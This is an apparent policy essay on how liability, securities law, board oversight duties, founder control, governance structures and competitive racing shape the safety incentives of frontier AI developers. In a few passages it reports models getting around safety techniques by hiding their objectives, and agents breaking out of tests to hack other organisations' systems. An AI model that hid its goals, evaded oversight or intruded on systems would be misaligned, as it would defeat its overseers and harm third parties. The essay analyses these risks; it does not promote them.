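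The largest payment shows how much the delay mattered. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 injury claims. Discounted at 10% a year, that was worth $29 million in 1984. A manager that year who foresaw the exact sum but thought there was a one in five chance of paying it would have counted it as a cost of less than $6 million. Long-term US government bonds paid more than 12% in 1984, so a 10% rate was not unusually high.

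DuPont's past pollution also weakened its incentive to stop. In May 1984, its managers noted that the company was already liable for 32 years of operation, so they needed to consider only the additional liability from continuing. An AI developer could reason similarly about a risky model that millions of people already use.

Shapira and Zingales also asked why legal liability, regulation and concern for reputation had all failed to stop the pollution. One reason, common to all three, was that DuPont controlled most of the information. Residents could not sue over a chemical they did not know was in their water. Regulators depended heavily on the company for information about it, and DuPont's reputation could not suffer from pollution the public had not heard about.

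This is only one case, available for study because lawyers eventually obtained the documents, and it cannot show how often respected companies make such choices. The conclusion also depends on how likely DuPont's managers thought they were to be caught, which nobody can now measure directly. But the case is strong evidence against assuming that good management and loyalty to shareholders will prevent serious harm, because managers who served shareholders more faithfully would not have stopped the pollution.

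An AI accident could be easier or harder to hide than the harm from C8. Hugging Face noticed the July breach within days, so a developer planning a similar test should not expect decades of secrecy. A model that gradually gave many users slightly worse medical advice would be more like the DuPont case, because the developer might be the only one with enough data to notice the pattern.

### What shareholders can sue over

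Shareholders can themselves sue a company that misleads them about risk. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement or omission in the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Later buyers usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which requires proof that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

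Courts can treat a warning as misleading if it presents a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2018, Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had discovered a flaw that exposed the private data of Google+ users. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer therefore has reason to tell investors about actual incidents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic, in the prospectus in its registration statement, describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets.

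But as with the states' deception claims against OpenAI, a company can comply by describing a danger without reducing it. An investor who bought shares after reading that a model might break into other people's computers will struggle to claim that the company hid this risk.

The law also limits what shareholders can recover. Under Section 11, nobody can recover more than the offer price. The company pays much of any settlement, directly or through its insurers, so some of the cost falls on people who still hold the shares. If a disaster bankrupts the company, its creditors, including the injured people, are paid before shareholders who sue over their losses. This is fair to the victims, but it makes a shareholder lawsuit almost worthless in the disasters that matter most.

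Disclosure may do more for safety by helping people other than investors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models could gain access to third parties' systems against a user's wishes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If an Anthropic agent later broke into a hospital's computers, the patients' lawyers could quote that warning to show that the company had foreseen the danger. A developer's lawyers must therefore choose between a vague warning, which exposes the developer to claims from investors, and a specific one, which supports claims from injured third parties.

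### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October, offered investors Class A shares with one vote each, although the founders keep voting control. Anthropic explains on the cover that it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Investors therefore knew before buying that the company might legally choose safety over some of their profit.

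Anthropic devoted 93 of its S-1 filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. A company trying only to protect itself could have been much less specific about its own products.

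Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. The company warned that misbehaving models could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. Yet in thezvi's reading of the company's filing, using AI to build better AI is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Investors learned less about what Anthropic spends to reduce these dangers. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in an earlier draft reviewed by Reuters, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but gave no spending figure. Anthropic had separately said that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing during a sample week in July. Investors would need such figures over several years to see whether safety work was keeping pace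 with the models.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. This is a fairer criticism of the law than of Anthropic. The SEC requires companies to describe what could hurt the value of their shares, so a danger to the public appears mainly as a possible cause of lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. The SEC also does not judge whether a company's plans are safe. The filing's cover carries the standard notice that the agency has neither approved the shares nor confirmed that the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

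Buyers were still willing to pay more than the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic had expected to charge (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The company sold 980 million shares at $83 when it listed in November, setting aside up to 20% of them for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The banks running the sale also had an option to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

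This demand is consistent with the payoff table, since buyers could lose at most $83 a share and might gain several times that. But it would also fit if investors thought Anthropic was safer than its rivals and would win customers for that reason. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The buyers have not yet had to bear the cost of keeping that promise. A long delay to a profitable model would be a better test of what they want, because the share price would show how much they minded waiting.

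## What directors must do, and who controls the developers

Managers, not shareholders, decide how carefully a developer runs its tests, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive if they think the company is taking too much risk. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware judges have largely settled what these duties require a board to do before a disaster happens.

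### The business judgment rule

Delaware judges presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the belief that it would benefit the company. This presumption is called the business judgment rule, and under it judges do not assess whether the decision was wise. Shareholders want directors to take commercial risks, and a reasonable risk can look foolish once it has failed.

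Suppose engineers tell the board in the earlier example that a test has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The directors discuss this and approve the test without spending anything on safety. If the accident happens, a court might well find the company negligent towards the victims. But shareholders would find it very hard to hold the directors liable, because the directors informed themselves and made a choice.

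Shareholders would have trouble winning damages even if the directors had been careless. Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have adopted such a clause. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders usually have to prove one of those. They also sue on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company. The injured patients in the hospital example could not bring such a case.

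### Four decisions on oversight

The duty of oversight, also called the Caremark duty, applies when directors fail to pay attention. It is named after a health care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that changed how the board supervised the company but gave shareholders no money. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable, and he thought this might be the hardest kind of claim to win in corporate law.

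Shareholders can win by proving that the board had no reporting system, or that it had one and ignored what it learned. Either way, they must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or disregarded clear warnings (Goodwin 2019).

For years judges dismissed nearly all such claims. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was a rare exception. Blue Bell Creameries made ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The shareholders alleged that managers decided for themselves whether to tell the board about food safety. The court found this inadequate for a subject it called "essential and mission critical",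 according to JD Supra.

Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had to follow food safety regulations. The court replied that nominal compliance did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). But the court, as Jones Day quotes it, required little more than that directors "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to put a reasonable system in place.

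In 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied *Marchand* to Boeing after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Zurn let the case against the directors proceed. They settled for $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with experience of aviation safety. The directors' insurers paid the full amount to Boeing, which recovered about 1% of the more than $20 billion the crashes had cost it.

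The 2022 decision about the software company SolarWinds is closer to AI. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. Shareholders sued, complaining that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack came to light. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case. A board committee had been briefed on cybersecurity, so a reporting system existed, though a poor one. He also observed that successful oversight claims had involved companies that broke the law. SolarWinds was the victim of a crime, and the shareholders had not identified a cybersecurity law that it broke. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

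### When the danger is legal

These decisions suggest that the duty of oversight is weaker where there are few safety laws. Blue Bell and Boeing made products covered by detailed federal safety rules, while SolarWinds faced no comparable cybersecurity rules. Frontier developers are more like SolarWinds. They don't need a federal licence to train a dangerous model, and the laws that do apply to their tests, including the hacking statutes, mostly require intent or knowledge.

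*Boeing* is the best evidence against this inference. Zurn was mainly concerned that the board had failed to monitor safety, and the shareholders did not need to show that it had ignored a breach of a particular rule. A judge could reason similarly about a developer that describes catastrophic risk in its prospectus, since its directors would find it hard to deny that safety was central to the business. Glasscock also left open whether an extreme failure to oversee a lawful business risk could amount to bad faith.

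The law professor Stephen Bainbridge argued in *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009) that managing risk does not differ in kind from obeying the law, so the same duty should cover both. But he warned that because companies make money by taking risks, a judge who reviewed a company's risk management could easily end up second-guessing its business decisions. That year, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee losses on subprime mortgages.

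The absence of a specific safety law would therefore probably not excuse a developer's board that never asked about safety. The lack of a law matters more when a board asks, hears about a serious danger and goes ahead. That decision is a business judgment if the project is lawful, but the business judgment rule does not protect directors who go ahead with an illegal project, even if they expect it to be profitable. The judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" in a 2011 case about Massey Energy, whose coal mine had exploded and killed 29 workers.

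A safety law can therefore influence a board through more than its fines. Suppose a statute required the developer in the example to isolate its test at a cost of $200 million, and the expected fine for ignoring it was only $1 million. A company that considered only its own costs would break the law. But its directors may not knowingly choose to do so, and shareholders could sue them if the resulting accident harmed the company. Without the statute, the directors could lawfully decide to save the money after hearing the same warning.

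The case against Meta's directors shows how a legal rule gives shareholders something to enforce. Shareholders alleged that the board had let the company, then called Facebook, break a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission about users' privacy. The directors and executives settled for $190 million after a trial began in July 2025. The shareholders could compare the company's conduct with its written promises to a regulator, which they could not have done if Facebook had merely been careless with lawful uses of data.

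Most frontier developers already have safety teams and some way of reporting to the board, so their directors would probably escape liability under *Marchand*. The duty gives directors a reason to hear about the next risky test but little reason to stop it. Whether they would want to stop it depends partly on who chose them and who can dismiss them.

### Founders who control the vote

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes in 2025 with roughly 13% of the shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. He is also the chief executive, so no board can remove him for long without his consent. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. They no longer run it, so they could replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if they thought he was taking too many risks.

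SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's share sale in June concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's offer price, which valued it at about $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $53 billion, so few shareholders could meet such a requirement.

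Founder control can help or harm safety. A founder with control can delay a model without fearing a revolt by impatient shareholders. But if he takes too much risk, nobody inside the company can overrule him. The Straits Times notes that Meta resisted shareholder proposals about its policies for years before its August settlement over children's safety. Outside investors were asking for more caution, and Zuckerberg's votes helped the company refuse.

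Some founders have tried to limit their own companies' power over AI. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure because its leaders did not think a single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but the company had dropped that status by May 2024.

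### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI went further than any of these companies. A nonprofit controlled its business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity and had no duty to increase investors' profits. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

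Altman's dismissal threatened OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and several venture capitalists pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also owned equity and expected to sell some of it soon. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

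Many people concluded that a board cannot put safety ahead of profit at a company that needs investors' money and highly paid staff. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody challenged it in court. They reinstated him because almost all of OpenAI's employees would otherwise have left. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that companies like OpenAI could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments needed to regulate them.

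Others blame the way the directors acted. They gave employees and the public almost no explanation, told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement, and had no permanent successor ready. A board that had documented its complaints and won over senior staff beforehand might have succeeded. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board, which reported the firm's finding that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. If so, the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous project, and the episode is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop one.

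OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, and Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Concern about safety and loss of trust are hard to separate when directors depend on the chief executive to tell them about the risks. The directors handled the dismissal badly, but even if they had handled it perfectly, they would still have faced employees with a lot of money at stake and a rival willing to hire them all. A board that stopped a profitable model would face the same problem unless the staff agreed with its reasons.

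### OpenAI under its foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and held about 26% of the shares at the time, while Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose the change. They obtained several conditions:

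- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take precautions, including halting a model's release.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not also be directors of the company.
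- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to how it is governed.

The first condition is stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance the public purpose against profit. The committee also has a specific power to stop a release, so the foundation can act without dismissing the chief executive and provoking another crisis.

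But when the new structure took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The third condition still allows most of them to sit on both boards. These directors are supposed to supervise decisions they may have made themselves as company directors. The foundation also funds its charitable work with its shares in the company, then worth about $130 billion, so it has a financial interest in the company's growth.

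OpenAI accepted these conditions because it had begun as a charity and state officials could have challenged the restructuring. The conditions are therefore a form of government supervision and poor evidence that private incentives are enough. An attorney general can enforce them, but would have to learn of a problem in time. Developers that started as ordinary companies face no such supervision.

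### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it was founded. Its directors must weigh profit, its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company has warned investors that this may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Directors who make such a choice are well protected in court.

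Directors who neglect the public purpose face almost as little legal risk. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the board balances these interests. In a listed company, they must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, about 24,100 shares would be enough, which a pension fund could easily own. People who are harmed by the company's models but don't hold enough shares cannot sue on this ground. Judges will also accept a balance chosen by informed directors with no personal interest in the decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Public benefit status therefore allows directors to be cautious but does little to require it.

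Anthropic relies mainly on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its purpose. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, and it kept this power after the share offering in November 2026. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the four directors it elects could outvote the other three and dismiss him.

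The founders control most other votes. Their company, Founder LLC, holds one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three remaining directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast those votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal incentive to favour profit over safety, but each would still keep about $4 billion.

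Several founders are also senior managers, so the trust is the main body that could overrule management. Before the offering, it had been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, who could have split evenly on a vote. Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

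The trustees choose their own successors, and the trust's governing agreement was not public at that point. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs it, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October. To thezvi, the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than one devoted to AI safety.

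He also thinks the prospectus lets the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Employees have a special class of shares with votes on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the trust could lose to the same kind of alliance between managers and staff that brought Altman back to OpenAI. Anthropic's employees would have less money at stake than OpenAI's did, at least on the shares they have promised to give away. They might side with the trust if they thought the danger was real.

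According to TIME, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's trust does have one advantage over OpenAI's old board, because it can change the directors gradually, without a sudden dismissal. But it cannot make employees stay, and Amazon and Google, as large shareholders and suppliers, would have commercial influence even without votes. No public dispute has tested whether the trustees would use their power against the founders.

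| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could remove the chief executive against his wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody, in practice |
| SpaceX | Musk | Nobody, in practice |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | The board, with the founders' support |
| OpenAI | The foundation | The company's board, or the foundation by replacing that board |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four and the founders effectively choose three | The four directors chosen by the trust |

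Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share has lapsed, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Staggered terms make a hostile takeover slower and harder, but they would also slow down shareholders who wanted to replace a board that had become careless.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, are not among them.

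The companies promised four "layers of controls and audits". They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

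The promise about training fills a gap in product liability, which probably does not cover an agent that escapes from a test. If the company had made and kept this promise, someone would have been checking the isolation of the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and the warnings OpenAI employees reportedly gave about its security might have reached the board. The committee would also give directors the kind of reporting system that Blue Bell and Boeing lacked.

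The four layers closely resemble the controls that American companies use for financial reporting. Congress strengthened the financial controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

| Layer in the accord | Closest equivalent in financial reporting | What the financial rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Controls over the company's accounts | Managers assess them publicly each year, and executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false reports |
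| Internal team | Internal audit department | The New York Stock Exchange requires one |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independent accounting firm | A federally supervised board sets standards and inspects the auditors |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee | The committee must hire and oversee the auditor, and the rules define independence |

By contrast, the accord does not create a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Accountants have agreed on rules for deciding whether a company has overstated its revenue, but AI researchers have no comparable test of whether a model is safe. An evaluator could confirm that a developer carried out every check it had promised without knowing whether those checks would catch a dangerous model.

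Audits can still change behaviour when they are compulsory. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the size at which managers had to report on their financial controls. Companies that had to report presented earnings more conservatively, but their audit fees rose and the smaller ones lost market value. This supports the idea that controls can restrain optimistic managers. The costs also suggest why a company might do the minimum if nobody can make it do more.

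Nobody can sue to enforce the accord itself. It is a one-page statement of voluntary commitments (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026) with no penalties or deadlines, and its terms are probably too vague for a judge to treat as a contract. Congress has not passed a law to back it. Trump characterised the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The vice president said he preferred, for the time being, to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

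Meta has already been subject to an enforceable version of this kind of oversight. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion over users' privacy and obtained an order requiring an independent privacy committee on the board, an outside assessor and regular certifications by Zuckerberg. In 2023, the commission said the assessor had found gaps in Meta's privacy programme and proposed tougher restrictions, which Meta opposed. The order did not guarantee good conduct, but it allowed the commission to act on the assessor's findings, whereas the accord requires only the company to act on an auditor's findings.

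The signatories' later conduct is hard to attribute to the accord. Anthropic's October prospectus describes a board committee on safety and risk with two members, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust fills both of their board seats, so the committee seems to fit the fourth layer well. But Anthropic also used an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but Dario Amodei had made that commitment before the accord, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee dates from 2024. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the developers, but he controls the election of Meta's directors, including any who would sit on a safety committee.

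In early October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February 2027.

The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. If a company told customers or investors that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, it could face the same kind of deception claims that several states have brought against OpenAI. If an auditor warned the board committee that a test was badly isolated and the directors did nothing, shareholders could use the auditor's report as evidence that the directors had ignored a clear warning. The shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, which would be much easier if ignoring the warning also meant breaking a law.

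## Competition, and how developers behaved in 2026

A company that wants to slow down has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. The fifth premise is that competition does not outweigh the threat of liability, and the fourth is that management can see and control the risk. Scott Bessent assumed both when he said that developers could slow down whenever they wanted. Events in 2026 bear on both assumptions. Agents from two leading developers broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and several developers then paused or delayed some of their work.

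### What it costs to slow down alone

Suppose two developers are competing for a lead worth $300 billion in future profits. If both keep their present pace, each has a 50% chance of winning it. A developer that slows down alone has only a 20% chance, so slowing down costs it an expected $90 billion. It also becomes less likely to cause a disaster, which saves it $30 billion in expected liability. It would still end up $60 billion worse off, so it does not slow down.

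The table shows how the developer would fare in each case, compared with neither company slowing down. The figures are invented.

| | Rival keeps its pace | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its pace | No change | +$90bn |
| Developer slows down | −$60bn | +$30bn |

If both slow down, each keeps its 50% chance and saves the $30 billion. Both would prefer this to racing, but they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better still by racing while the other slowed down.

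Liability would solve the problem if slowing down saved each developer more than $90 billion in expected damages, because each would then slow down whatever the other did. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer could pay at most $1 trillion, lowering its chance of a ruinous judgment by three percentage points would save it $30 billion. For it to slow down even if the other did not, the reduction would have to be more than nine points, however far the harm exceeded $1 trillion.

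Bessent is right that no law forces a developer to hurry. But Trump, the president he serves, wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Pringle noted. If that is true, a developer that waits risks losing a lead worth far more than $300 billion, and the liability needed to outweigh that lead rises in proportion.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal version of the race argument. In their model, each team's position in the race is its skill minus the effort it puts into safety, and the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster. A team slightly behind can win by cutting its precautions, which gives the leader a reason to cut its own. Adding more teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger.

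In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to companies that already face lawsuits and can lose customers. They argued that these incentives make a company invest in safety, but that it will invest less if it is racing. Drug companies also gain from being first, and the most plausible reason they gave for why these companies do not abandon safety was that regulation, liability and customers together make selling unsafe drugs expensive. Drug makers therefore show that private incentives can withstand competition, but only in an industry where nobody may sell a new drug without official approval.

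Askell and colleagues also admitted that being first may not be worth much, because later companies can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy some of its research. In the example, if the developer's chance fell from 50% to 45% when it slowed down alone, it would lose $15 billion and save $30 billion, so it would slow down. The race argument therefore depends on how quickly a lead disappears, which varies between companies and from month to month.

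*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If a developer's restraint led its rival to slow down too, the developer would be choosing between gaining $30 billion and gaining nothing. Whether rivals would respond this way depends on what they can see of each other's behavior and whether they trust each other.

### When rivals might slow down together

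Developers face this choice repeatedly. Suppose the same $300 billion contest recurs with every generation of models, and each developer slows down only as long as the other has always done so. A developer that breaks the arrangement collects $90 billion once but gives up $30 billion in every later round. It will keep to the arrangement if it values a dollar in the next round at 67 cents or more today. If its rival would take two rounds to notice the cheating, it could collect the $90 billion twice, and the threshold rises to about 82 cents.

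*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this more fully. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of their top speed. A disaster is possible only once a firm gets ahead of the safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

In the simplest case this risk is a constant λ per year. If both firms' profits grow at a rate *k* when they race, they grow at *gk* when both firms keep level with safety research. The firms are better off keeping level than racing only if

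λ > (1 − *g*) × *k*

Suppose profits grow by 10% a year in a race and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Both firms would then prefer to race unless the risk of disaster exceeded 5% a year, or roughly 40% over ten years. They tolerate so much risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they also counted society's losses, which liability is meant to make them do.

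At moderate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms may get stuck racing because each expects the other to race. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while before releasing it, because the firm can build up a lead before its rival responds.

Armstrong and his co-authors found the opposite about information, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. The results differ because teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot react, whereas firms in the newer model can watch each other and retaliate. Real developers release AI systems every few months, so the newer model fits them better in this respect. But they keep their best internal systems private, which is the condition that makes pacing hard.

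Whether rivals trust each other to stop also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines firms that suspect their rival might never stop, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would have preferred to stop. The paper opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

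People in a laboratory behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind that built up a risk to themselves. Their choices depended on early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, as well as on how much risk they liked to take. The participants were not running companies with lawyers and boards, but they did bear the risks they took. Most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on others, so executives have less reason than the participants to hold back.

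A third developer that stays outside an agreement between two others may also cause it to fail. In the example, slowing down together saves each developer $30 billion, so the agreement is worthwhile only if the outsider reduces each one's chance of winning by less than ten percentage points. Amodei has estimated that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, a joint pause of a few weeks would be fairly safe commercially, but two years would be long enough for Chinese developers to catch up.

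### The waiver Amodei asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei acted in September mainly because developers were using AI to build better AI faster than safety research could follow, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. He proposed first putting independent evaluators inside each developer, then coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and finally seeking cooperation between governments.

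Wright quotes Amodei asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Bessent called this "a waiver on liability" when he spoke to the House committee, according to FedScoop. But an antitrust waiver and a liability exemption would affect different people. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by three months, and customers paid more for the old ones as a result. An antitrust waiver could stop those customers from suing over the agreement. If an Anthropic agent deleted a hospital's records during the delay, the injured patients could still sue for negligence under an antitrust waiver, but not under a liability exemption.

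Amodei has since explicitly rejected such an exemption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he wrote that regulation should not weaken tort liability and that obeying the rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits. He also disagreed with people who think liability is enough to ensure safety, and said that both regulation and liability were necessary. The blogger thezvi quotes these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with him on both points.

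Even a narrow antitrust waiver had many opponents. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner, said the developers seemed to want a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, by the antimonopoly writers Hanley and Rao (2026), called the request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also feared the waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

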